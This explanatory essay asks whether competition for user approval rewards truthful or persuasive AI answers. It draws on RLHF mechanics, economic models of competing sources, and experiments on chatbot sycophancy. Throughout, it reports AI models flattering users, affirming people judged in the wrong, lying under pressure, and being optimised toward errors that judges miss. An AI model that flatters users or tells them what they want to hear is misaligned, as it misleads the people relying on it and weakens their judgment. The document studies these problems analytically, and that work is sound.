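# Does competition for user approval select AI answers for truth or for persuasiveness?

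## What it means to select answers by approval

A chatbot can answer the same question in many ways, and its developer has to decide which kinds of answer it will give most often. Developers base much of that decision on approval, which is any signal that a person or a stand-in judge liked an answer, such as a vote, rating, click, purchase or return visit. Selection is any process that makes approved answers, or the models that give them, more common. People may approve of an answer because it is right, because it agrees with them, or because it sounds confident. Which reason matters most depends a good deal on who is judging and what they know at the time.

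### Who judges, and when

Answers first compete for approval before release, when raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt and the developer trains the model on their choices. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that professional workforces produce this data for the most popular models, following long and detailed instructions. Paid raters can look things up, at least in principle, but they usually have no stake in the question and never face the consequences of the answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, lists AI feedback and task verifiers as further sources of preference labels. A verifier is a program that checks the work, for example by running code against tests, so within its narrow field it has access to the right answer.

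Models also compete for approval on public leaderboards. On the best-known one, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one or declare a tie. Anyone can vote within a minute of reading the answers, using only what they already know.

Developers also run product tests, in which they give a new version to a small share of their users and compare the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes tests of this kind, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These users have a real use for the answer, but they often ask because they don't know it, and most click before they have acted on what they read. After withdrawing an update that users had liked in testing, OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

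The slowest judgment is the choice of provider. Someone who renews a subscription after three months has seen some of the advice work and some of it fail, and so knows more than a leaderboard voter. But users discover only some of the errors. If they were given the wrong date for a battle and never had to use it, the mistake won't affect whether they renew.

### Accurate, honest, persuasive, sycophantic

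Suppose a user with a cold writes that antibiotics will surely clear it up faster. That is false because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria.

Accuracy is how often an answer is correct, measured against something other than the audience's opinion. "No, antibiotics don't work on colds" is accurate.

Honesty is saying what one has reason to believe, with the confidence the evidence supports. A model whose training material was wrong about antibiotics could give an honest but inaccurate answer, such as "Probably yes, but I'm not certain, so ask a pharmacist." The word "probably" expresses less confidence than a plain "yes", which matters for calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. The larger models tested were more accurate but no more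 honest, and many leading models of the time lied when pressured to.

Persuasiveness is how often an answer wins a judge's choice, whether or not it is correct. The answer "Yes. Most people feel the difference within 48 hours, and a full course stops the cold coming back" is invented, but it might well beat the plain "no". True answers can also be persuasive.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating users beyond what the facts support. The reply "Yes, and good for you for listening to your body" would be an example.

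Researchers disagree about whether a sycophantic answer has to contain a mistake. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the most popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who meant answers that match the user's beliefs at the expense of truthful ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, count only agreement with a false belief. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) likewise says that identifying sycophancy requires knowing whether the user was right, because confirming a correct claim is simply helpful. But Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, argue that a factually accurate answer can still be flattery. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) doesn't require a factual error either. Under its definition, warmth alone is not enough, and three conditions must hold: the user gives a cue that invites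 agreement, the response moves toward it, and independent judgment suffers as a result.

The wide definition suits personal advice, where often no fact settles the matter, but the narrow one is much easier to score. The choice affects the measured rate of sycophancy, so rates from studies that use different definitions aren't directly comparable.

### How ratings become behavior

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic method for using people's ratings to train a model. Lambert describes it in three steps.

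1. The developer trains a language model to follow instructions.
2. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict which answer they will pick.
3. The language model produces a large number of answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the text from degenerating.

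Raters supply only choices, while the third step needs scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the chance that a judge prefers A is

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If raters pick A 70% of the time, the gap a − b comes to ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, and no particular score marks an answer as true. Lambert similarly points out that the chosen answer in the data is often just the better of those offered, and that all of them may be wrong.

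### A model of one contest

The model below illustrates how often we should expect a true answer to win. Its numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy and don't come from any real audience.

A true but unwelcome answer ("no, antibiotics won't help") meets a false but pleasing one ("yes, they will"). With probability d the user spots the falsehood and picks the true answer. Otherwise the user goes by feel, and picks the pleasing answer with probability p. The true answer therefore wins with probability

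d + (1 − d)(1 − p)

This is more than half only if d exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). The threshold is about 0.29 for p = 0.7 and about 0.44 for p = 0.9. Even if every user who misses the error prefers the pleasing answer (p = 1), d only needs to be just above 0.5. If p is 0.5 or less, any d above zero is enough.

A minority of alert users can be enough, but d depends on the question as much as on the person. It is close to 1 for a sum that the user can check, but may be close to 0 for a medical question, and people mostly ask about things they don't know. Shapira and colleagues raise a version of this worry about training data. If people rate the answers to their own prompts, those who hold a misconception will tend to reward answers that repeat it. The researchers conjecture that separate raters would produce less sycophantic models, but they have not tested this.

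*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) offers a hint about p. In the study, 500 people talked with three unlabeled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. The study doesn't measure p, because there were three options and the topics were personal dilemmas with no planted falsehood. Still, 54.6% is well above the third expected by chance, so the preference for agreement looks real.

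The model omits, among other things, the users who will notice the falsehood and pick it anyway because it is what they wanted to hear. If one in ten of those who notice do this, the threshold for p = 0.7 rises from 0.29 to 0.33.

Counting wins can also mislead when raters' choices are used to train a reward model. Shapira and colleagues prove that, where the Bradley-Terry formula fits those choices, the average reward follows the average log-odds (the logarithm of wins over losses) of the contests between agreeing and correcting answers, not the share of contests won. Suppose agreeing answers beat nine out of ten corrections by 60 to 40 and lose to the tenth by 99 to 1. They win 54% of contests overall, but the average log-odds, and therefore the reward, slightly favor the corrections because the one heavy loss outweighs the nine narrow wins.

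### Many rounds

A small disadvantage for honest answers compounds when selection is repeated. Suppose honest answers win 45% of contests, and each round multiplies their odds by 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If they start at 50% of answers, they make up 45% after one round, 27% after five, about 12% after ten and less than 2% after twenty. If they instead win 55% of contests, ten rounds raise their share from 50% to 88%. Which side of the line d falls on therefore matters much more than how far it is from the line.

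Theory supports this multiplication. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a loop in which users pick their favorite from several outputs and the next model trains on the picks. When users choose among very many candidates, each round multiplies an output's share by the exponential of its reward, then rescales the shares to add to one. A 45% win rate corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of −0.20, and exp(−0.20) is again 0.82. The paper also shows that ten such rounds are equivalent to a single run of RLHF with one tenth of the drift penalty that would match one round, so the number of rounds can represent how hard a developer optimizes as well as how often.

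The ten-round figure above is a fast case, because the shift is weaker when users choose among fewer answers. If they see only two at a time, the same 45% win rate leaves honest answers at about 27% after ten rounds and about 12% after twenty.

Including outside data in training slows or stops the decline in honest answers. If a fifth of each round's training data came from a fixed source that was half honest, the honest share in the fast version would settle near 33% instead of heading for zero. Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing in real data keeps the model within a bounded distance of where it began. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, also model users' tastes as drifting toward whatever the model serves them. In their equations, an output that starts with a large enough lead takes over completely, while enough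 reference data leads to one stable mixture whatever the starting point. If tastes do drift this way, p is not constant and could rise as people get used to being agreed with.

In real language models, repeated training amplifies a trait only under some conditions. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then trained each generation on the last one's output. The trait mostly stayed the same or faded, and it grew in only 12 of the 270 runs that used free-form documents. It grew reliably when preference training marked the newest model's answers as preferred over the original model's and the weights carried over between rounds. When each round restarted from the original model, growth mostly disappeared. The preference runs did not test sycophancy, and a fixed rule rather than a human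 judge set the preferences. Still, the results suggest that repetition alone does little to amplify a trait, and that compounding requires both a preference signal favoring the newer answers and a model that keeps its earlier training.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether selecting answers by reward makes them more truthful or more sycophantic. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then drew several answers from a model and kept only the one with the highest reward. Drawing more candidates made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and more truthful on the rest.

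Only evidence can show where real audiences stand, and each kind bears on a different part of the question. Economists who model competing sources work out when a rival gains by exposing a falsehood, which would raise d. Experiments on agreeable answers come closest to measuring p. Experiments on confidence bear on both d and p, since a sure tone can please a reader and also hide a mistake. Researchers who train models to win an audience increase the strength of selection, and strong optimization can itself lower d if the model learns to produce errors that judges miss. Debate, in which two AIs argue before a judge, is an attempt to raise d by giving one AI the job of finding the other's flaws, and training through debate adds selection. Leaderboards and product tests combine d, p and selection under real conditions, often with no record of which answer was correct. Recommender systems and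 search engines have been through far more rounds of selection than chatbots have, so they provide the longest record of the effects of repetition, although their users were mostly choosing videos and links.

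## Economic theory on when competing sources reveal the truth

Economists have long asked whether competition makes biased sources more informative, mostly with advertisers, lawyers and newspapers in mind. A rival gains by exposing a falsehood only if the audience can recognize it as false and would rather not be told it. Economists disagree less about this logic than about how far audiences meet those two conditions.

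### Claims that a rival can disprove

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, assume that sources can hide facts but can't invent them. Suppose a used-car dealer has an inspection report and can show it or withhold it, but can't forge it. A suspicious buyer assumes that a missing report is a bad one, so every dealer with anything better than the worst report shows it, and the buyer learns the truth even without competition. A trusting buyer, who doesn't wonder why the report is missing, gets fooled. Competition protects the trusting buyer, because a rival dealer with the same report will show it whenever it is bad, and the first dealer will show it whenever it is good. More generally, all the facts come out if, whatever the truth is, some informed party wants it known.

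The argument carries over to AI answers where users can check the evidence. A rival can point out that a quotation is missing from the cited page, or that a piece of code fails its test. It is harder to disprove on the spot that most people with a cold feel better within 48 hours of taking antibiotics. Once sources can invent things, a false "the report is fine" competes with a true "the report is bad", and the trusting buyer is back to guessing. (Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie is a question for the debate experiments.)

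*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) models sources that choose how much to find out and pass on. Each source commits in advance to a way of producing information, such as the design of a drug trial, and the audience knows the design and interprets the results correctly. Sources do not lie, but they can choose a vague test. In general, competition can increase or decrease how much they reveal. If each source can single-handedly bring about any outcome more informative than what the others provide, competing sources never reveal less than they would if they colluded, regardless of their aims. This guarantee no longer holds if each source can only run its own separate test, because a rival may be unable to supply exactly the information that is missing. Even where the guarantee holds, sources that all prefer a poorly informed audience may reveal little when competing, because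 they would also reveal little when colluding.

Sources often reveal more when they have more rivals. In *Competitive Information Disclosure by Multiple Senders* (2020), Au and Kawai study sellers who each reveal something about the quality of their own offer. Each seller discloses more as the number of sellers grows, and approaches full disclosure as that number grows without limit. In a laboratory study also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that two senders speaking in turn revealed more in total than a single sender did.

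But *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which making another AI model available lowers users' average benefit. Two platforms each choose one model to offer, and each of two equally large groups of users uses whichever platform benefits it more. With two models available, the platforms choose different ones, and the average benefit is 0.85. When a third model that is fairly good for everyone is added, both platforms switch to it, and the average falls to 0.84. The loss is tiny and the example is artificial, but the loss occurs even though these users judge their own benefit perfectly.

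### Users who learn the truth later, and users who don't want it

Often the audience can't check a claim when it hears it but may learn later whether it was true. Gentzkow and Shapiro show in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) that a source that wants to look well informed may tell people what they already believe, even if those people care only about accuracy.

A hypothetical example shows why. A user thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true. Half of all sources are experts who are always right, and the rest are mediocre, with private evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. A mediocre source sees evidence that the statement is false. Combining that evidence with the initial 70% estimate, it should think the statement is 63% likely to be false. If it says "false" and the truth never emerges, the user's estimate of the chance that it is an expert drops from 50% to 44%, because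 experts contradict the user less often than mediocre sources do. If it says "true" instead, that estimate rises to 53%, so the source improves its reputation by agreeing with the user.

If the truth always emerges, a correct report raises the estimate to 56% and an incorrect one lowers it to zero. The mediocre source then averages 35% if it reports its evidence and 20% if it agrees. With these numbers, honesty is the better policy when the truth comes out more than about 38% of the time, assuming users expect mediocre sources to report what they see. Independent rivals can help because each is another way for the truth to reach the user. This predicts that AI answers will be accurate on questions where the user sees the result, such as whether a recipe works or a program runs, and will agree with the user on questions where the user never learns the outcome.

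Mullainathan and Shleifer, in *The Market for News* (2005), assume instead that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. Readers also dislike slant, and both kinds of displeasure grow with the square of the distance. Say the evidence puts the benefit of a treatment at 2 on a ten-point scale and all readers believe it is 8. A newspaper that prints r then displeases its readers by

χ(r − 2)² + φ(r − 8)²

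where χ is their dislike of slant and φ their dislike of contradiction. The best r lies a fraction φ/(φ + χ) of the way from the evidence to the belief. With equal weights that is 5, and if contradiction bothers readers three times as much as slant, it is 6.5. A second newspaper doesn't change this. It forces the price down, but a paper that printed the honest 2 would lose its readers to the one that printed 5.

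When readers disagree with each other, competing newspapers split the audience and slant their coverage toward the extremes. Someone who reads all the newspapers can then piece together an unbiased picture, so the two economists conclude that diversity among readers improves accuracy more than competition itself does. Probably few people would read them all, since readers in the model pay to avoid having their beliefs contradicted.

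Both models predict that sources will agree with their audience, but the remedies differ. Better feedback fixes the reputation problem. It does little for readers who know that a paper is slanted and buy it for that reason. The equivalent AI users notice a falsehood and choose the answer anyway. How many users do this is a question for experiments on people's taste for agreement.

### Rewards for engagement

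On many platforms the user doesn't choose among sources at all. An algorithm does, using engagement: clicks, replies, shares, viewing time and return visits. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who can raise engagement either by making better content or by adding tricks such as clickbait, which are cheaper. Quality benefits the user and tricks do harm. In their simplest example,

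user's benefit = quality − tricks/t + α
engagement = quality + tricks

where t is the user's tolerance for tricks and α is what the user gets from content that nobody put any effort into. The platform shows whichever item scores highest on engagement, among those the user would accept, and the user accepts anything that is at least as good as leaving.

If t = 1, α = 1 and tricks take no effort, a creator who makes something of quality 0.5 can add 1.5 units of tricks before the user leaves. Engagement is then 2, and the user's benefit is 0.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0. Every creator has the same incentive to add tricks, so competition drives the user's benefit to zero whatever the quality. If the platform picked content at random, creators would have no reason to put effort into quality or tricks, and the user would get a benefit of 1 from the effortless content. Immorlica and colleagues prove that choosing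 by engagement leaves users worse off than choosing at random whenever users are alike and α is positive. With two types of user, either method can be better.

When tricks take no effort and users are alike, people still consume content of the same average quality as they would if the platform rewarded quality directly, but the tricks cancel what they gain from that quality. Items with more tricks also tend to have higher quality, because creators have to make up for the annoyance. Making tricks harder to produce can lower quality, because creators who still need them spend effort on them that would otherwise have gone into quality.

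The researchers looked for this pairing of quality and tricks in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, using a tweet's angriness as a measure of tricks and its number of "favorites" as a measure of quality. The rank correlation between the two was weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Favorites are also a poor measure of quality because a favorite is itself a form of approval, so the data may only show that angry tweets get more approval.

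Users in this model judge their own benefit without error, a simplification that the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. They are harmed because they can act on that judgment only by staying or leaving. Applying the model to chatbots instead of feeds is a large extrapolation, because an AI developer is both the platform and the creator. If the result carries over, a developer who trains on engagement would add flattery until users were close to leaving, and the most capable AI models might flatter as much as any. Users would have more power if they could compare several providers and pick the most beneficial.

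### Biased providers that pull in different directions

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a game between a user with that power and several AI providers. The user has to choose an action, and the best one depends on facts that the user doesn't fully know. The providers know more, but each has its own aims, which depend on the user's action and the facts.

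1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, meaning a fixed way of responding to anything the user might write. In practice this is the released model.
2. The user learns all the rules and decides how to use the models.
3. The facts of the case arise, the user talks with one or more models, and then acts.
4. The user and all the providers receive their payoffs, including providers whose model the user ignored.

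The researchers look at equilibria, situations where no provider could do better if it alone changed its rule. They compare the user's payoff in these equilibria with the payoff from a single, perfectly aligned provider, meaning one that wants exactly what the user wants.

No provider has to be close to that ideal. Instead, some weighted average of the providers' aims has to approximate the user's. If u(a, y) is the user's payoff from action a when the facts are y, and U₁ to U_k are the providers' payoffs, there must be weights w₁ to w_k, none negative and adding to one, and a constant c, such that

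|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every set of facts. The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull, so the condition says that the user's aims lie in or near the convex hull of the providers' aims. The error ε measures how near.

The researchers illustrate this with drug companies that sponsor medical AIs. As a numerical example, suppose half of a doctor's patients need drug A and half need drug B, and the doctor can't tell which. The right drug is worth 10 points to the patient and the wrong one is worth 4. Each company cares about patients, but also gains 8 points whenever the doctor prescribes its drug.

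| Prescription | Patient | Company A | Company B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, correctly | 10 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Drug B, correctly | 10 | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| Drug A, wrongly | 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Drug B, wrongly | 4 | 4 | 12 | 8 |

Each company would rather sell its own drug to the wrong patient (a payoff of 12) than see that patient get the right drug from its rival (10). But the average of the two companies' payoffs is always the patient's payoff plus 4, so the biases cancel and ε is zero.

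If company A had the only model, the model would recommend drug A every time. A doctor with nothing else to go on might as well follow the advice, and patients would average 7. Company A would average 15, against 14 if its model were honest. Suppose company B enters, and the doctor uses whichever model does more for patients. As long as the doctor stays with A's model, company B averages only 7. By offering an honest model, it would win the doctor over and average 14. It could also win with a model only slightly better than A's, but then A would have reason to offer a better one still. This competition ends only when patients average the full 10. At any lower patient average v, the companies' payoffs add up to 2v + 8, less than the 28 they would share under honest advice, so at least one of them gains by switching to an honest model.

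The general proof works the same way. In equilibrium, no provider would gain by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned provider would use. The average of the providers' payoffs, weighted by w, therefore wouldn't rise with the switch either. That average is close to the user's own payoff, so the user must already be within 2ε of the best possible result. The weights are used only in the proof, so nobody has to know them.

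Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the result.

- The user consults all the models. If a perfectly aligned model could have led the user to the best action, the user does within 2ε as well in every equilibrium.
- The user is less strategic, reports beliefs honestly during the conversation, and picks better actions more often but not always. The user still does nearly as well as possible, provided that the user's information and the AIs' information overlap in a suitable way.
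- The user tests the models, then signs up with the single best one. The loss is again at most 2ε, with no further condition on the information.

### What the proof needs from users

The third version looks most like a real market, in which a company tries several models and then buys one, but the buyer has to notice when a provider's switch to honest advice makes its model more beneficial than the others. That requires knowing how each model behaves across all the cases that matter and measuring the resulting benefit. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume optimal use of the models and correct beliefs, and that finding the equilibria may be computationally implausible.

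Suppose the doctor instead chooses the model that sounds more assured, which is company A's. If company B switches to honest advice, the doctor stays with A, company B still gets 7, and so do the patients. The companies still compete hard, but over tone. To win the doctor over, B needs a model that sounds more assured than A's, and that model can recommend drug B every time.

A few careful doctors restore part of the incentive to be honest. If 20% of doctors measured the benefit and the rest stayed with A, honesty would raise company B's average from 7 to 8.4. But the other 80% would still prescribe badly, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover their patients.

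The second version of the result allows the user to make mistakes, but only random ones that never favor the flattering answer. The user picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(λ × expected benefit), where λ measures how carefully the user chooses. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with expected benefit in place of the hidden score. These mistakes lower the user's expected benefit by at most ln(number of actions)/λ, or about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 with two actions and λ = 10. In real ratings, however, the hidden score can include tone and agreement, and a user with a higher λ would follow that score more reliably.

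The bound for this version is also very loose. One part of the estimation error is 10ζ^(1/3), where ζ measures how closely the user and AI agree. With two actions and a 1% chance of failing to reach agreement, the proof guarantees this part is below 0.1 only after about 600 trillion rounds of conversation. Real conversations might converge far sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

Collecting opinions from providers that ignore each other is also not enough. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defense lawyer. The defendant is guilty with a probability of two thirds, and the judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The two lawyers' aims add up to the judge's. If each lawyer plans without considering the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict by default. The defense lawyer presents every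 innocent defendant and half the guilty ones as innocent, so the judge sees even odds of guilt and acquits. The judge hears both lawyers but still averages 5/3 points instead of the 2 that full disclosure would give. Full disclosure requires the lawyers to respond to each other's strategies.

### When every provider has the same bias

Weighted averaging can cancel opposed biases, but it cannot remove a bias that every company shares. In a variant of the example, half the patients need a drug and half need only rest, with 10 points for the right treatment and 4 for the wrong one. Both companies now gain 8 points whenever the doctor prescribes any drug, perhaps because they jointly own the pharmacies. If both models always recommend a drug, patients average 7 points and each company 15. Honest advice would give patients 10 and each company 14, so neither company switches. Even a doctor who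 measures everything perfectly has no better model to choose. The closest fit leaves ε at 4, so the theorem guarantees patients only 10 − 2 × 4 = 2 points, less than they would get from guesswork.

This failure depends on the companies caring what the doctor prescribes but not whose model the doctor uses. Real providers also want customers. Suppose each company earned a fee when the doctor used its model, and they split the fee when their models were equally good. If the doctor noticed even tiny improvements, each company would outdo the other with slightly more honest advice until both were fully honest. If the doctor noticed only the jump to complete honesty, the fee would have to exceed 2 points for competition to have this effect. Competition for customers can therefore remove a shared bias that customers can see. But when the bias is toward answers that customers like, competing for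 customers strengthens it.

Providers can also share mistakes. The theorem compares the user's result with the best advice that the AIs' information allows, so competition can't correct a falsehood that every model learned. Collina and colleagues do show that enough imperfect models will satisfy their condition if each model's aims equal the user's plus independent random error. For ten actions, ten possible states of the facts, an ε of 0.1 and 95% certainty, their formula requires 415 models if all are weighted equally. A well-chosen weighting might need far fewer. But developers who learn from each other's methods and similar data are unlikely to make independent errors, and adding more models doesn't average out an error they all share.

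### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of models can come closer to a person's values than any single model. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios in the role of an ordinary person, then produced 100 "misaligned" raters by rewording the instructions. The best weighted average of their ratings had about 52% less squared error than the best single rater. Because the same model played both the person and the raters, the test would not have detected any bias built into it.

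The movie test is more convincing because its target was average ratings from real people. The best weighted average cut the error by about 71%, while a plain average did worse than the best single rater. On opinion surveys, mixes of nine language models also matched individual respondents better than any one model. These figures all measure average error, but the theorem requires a limit on the worst-case error. A mix of models could fit most questions well and still miss on the few where all the models are biased in the same direction.

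The researchers also simulated the third version of the game with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts and often better, and adding a second provider usually brought a clear gain. The simulated user always picked the most beneficial provider, so the simulations test the mathematics but not how people choose.

### Personalized answers

A real provider serves many users with different aims. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) compare providers that can tailor a model to each user with providers that must offer everyone the same one. They assume that each provider's aims split into separate parts, one per user, and that for every user some positively weighted mix of those parts approximates what the user wants. Under these assumptions, personalization lets every user do nearly as well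 in every equilibrium as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that knows only what the providers have in common. Without personalization, there can be an equilibrium in which no user learns anything.

In a version of their example, two users each need to know which of 20 treatments works. For each user, the right treatment is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0.1, and a blind guess is worth 0.05 on average. Provider 1 gains 0.25 if user 1 chooses correctly and 0.75 if user 2 does nothing. Provider 2 has the same payoffs with the users swapped. If the providers can only speak to both users at once, both stay silent, because each gets 0.75 from silence and would get 0.25 if the answer were revealed. The users do nothing and get 0.1 each. If the providers can speak privately, provider 1 tells user 1 and provider 2 tells user 2. Both users then get 1, and each provider gets 0.25 instead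 of the 0.75 it would get if both stayed silent.

Competition can still force providers that offer everyone the same model to be honest, but under a stronger condition: each provider's aims must be a mix of its users' aims that gives each one positive weight, and the provider must be able to reveal everything it knows. That condition is harder to meet. In tests on opinion surveys, its fitting error was roughly 30 to 40% larger than the weaker condition's, and many single models gave almost no weight to at least one group of users. One new user can also ruin the outcome for existing users, which doesn't happen with personalization.

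This again assumes that users pick the provider that benefits them most. If they pick the one that agrees with them, personalization could have the opposite effect. Newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model could slant only toward whole groups of readers, while a personalized chatbot could slant toward each user separately, and no user would see the versions given to others.

### Assumptions and predictions

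Theory can't establish how often real users meet each of these assumptions, or how large a difference in quality must be for them to notice it. The same person may meet different assumptions on the same day. A programmer who runs the code an AI wrote is close to Milgrom and Roberts's buyer, but may want only reassurance when asking about a quarrel with a friend.

| Model | Users | Sources | Prediction |
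|---|---|---|---|
| Milgrom and Roberts | Can check claims, though they may be trusting | Can hide facts but not invent them; someone gains from each truth | The facts come out |
| Gentzkow and Kamenica | Know how each source selects its information | Each can add whatever is missing | Competition reveals no less than collusion |
| Gentzkow and Shapiro | Want accuracy, and judge sources partly by their own beliefs | Want to look well informed | Agreement where outcomes stay hidden, accuracy where they emerge |
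| Mullainathan and Shleifer | Enjoy confirmation | Can slant | Slant toward shared beliefs; extremes where readers differ |
| Immorlica and colleagues | Judge their benefit correctly, but can only accept or leave | Earn rewards for engagement | Quality comes with tricks that can cancel its benefit |
| Collina and colleagues, one user | Know how the models behave and choose by benefit | Have biases that cancel | Nearly the result of a perfectly aligned AI; no such promise under a shared bias |
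| Collina and colleagues, many users | Choose by benefit, with differing aims | Have biases that cancel for each user | Good results with personalization; possible silence without it |

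## Experiments on whether people prefer answers that agree with them

Mullainathan and Shleifer assume in their model that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. To test whether real people do, researchers vary how much an AI agrees with someone and measure how much that person likes it, trusts it or wants to use it again.

In influential early work from 2023, Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. They also found that both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written answer that went along with a misconception over one that corrected it. Most later experiments deal with personal advice or with decisions that depend on taste, where often nobody can say which answer was right. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how much people like agreement than of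 how often people choose it over the truth.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often AI models side with users. They gave 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, 3,027 requests for personal advice and compared the replies with advice from people. They report in their summary that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American treated this as a relative figure in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, telling readers that a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm their view.

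The gap is in percentage points. In the preprint, which has the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list how often each adviser endorsed the user's action, among replies that clearly took a side. Humans did so 39% of the time and the models between 77% and 94%, averaging 87%. The models' average was therefore 48 points higher, more than twice the human rate. A relative increase of 49% would have put it at only 58%. A chart caption in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* also gives the gaps in points, from 38 for the least agreeable model to 55 for the most.

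Most replies took no clear side, and these percentages leave them out. Across all replies, the models openly endorsed the user about 25% of the time and openly disapproved about 3% of the time. For the human advisers, the figures were 12% and 19%. The models endorsed users more often than the human advisers did, but the larger difference is that the models rarely disapproved.

The human advice had also been selected by approval, since nearly all of it consisted of top-rated Reddit comments, with a few replies from professional columnists. The voters were mostly onlookers with no stake in the user's self-image, and the comments they upvoted most were more often critical than supportive. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that using raters other than the user would produce less sycophantic models. It doesn't show that the onlookers were right, because Reddit readers may simply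 enjoy seeing people criticized.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the rate at which humans cleared the poster is necessarily zero. The models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of these posts and read a reply that cleared or blamed them. In one post, the writer had announced a pregnancy at a family Christmas three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds.

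People whose AI took their side felt more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and by 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined conflicts and by 0.49 in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received a supportive AI reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received a critical one.

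Participants also rated the supportive AI's replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than the critical AI's across the experiments. In the live chats, they reported 8% more trust in the supportive AI's competence and 9% more in its integrity. They rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher, or about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. In written comments, they described the supportive AI as objective or unbiased about as often as the critical one (7% and 8%). They rated replies higher when they thought a human had written them, but agreement swayed them just as much when they thought an AI had.

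But the researchers told the critical AI in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. They had deliberately looked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody knew who had been in the wrong. So the AI must have blamed some participants unfairly, and those participants had good reason to trust it less. The experiments therefore show that people prefer an AI that defends them to one that accuses them, which is a much weaker finding than a preference for flattery over fair advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and add that people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

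### Against a neutral AI

Ibrahim and colleagues, whose three-way choice gave the 54.6% figure for the sycophantic AI, did build a neutral version. They had GPT-4o write a normal reply, then used a second pass to remove any validating language. In one of their studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the neutral or the sycophantic AI. Those with the sycophantic AI rated it 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for boosting their esteem. (A standard deviation measures how much people's ratings vary; researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.) The two AIs scored about the same on practical advice and new perspectives.

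So people like agreement even when the alternative doesn't accuse them of anything, because it makes them feel supported. The reasons they gave in the three-way choice fit this. Those who picked the sycophantic AI were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who picked the challenging one more often called its advice the most objective.

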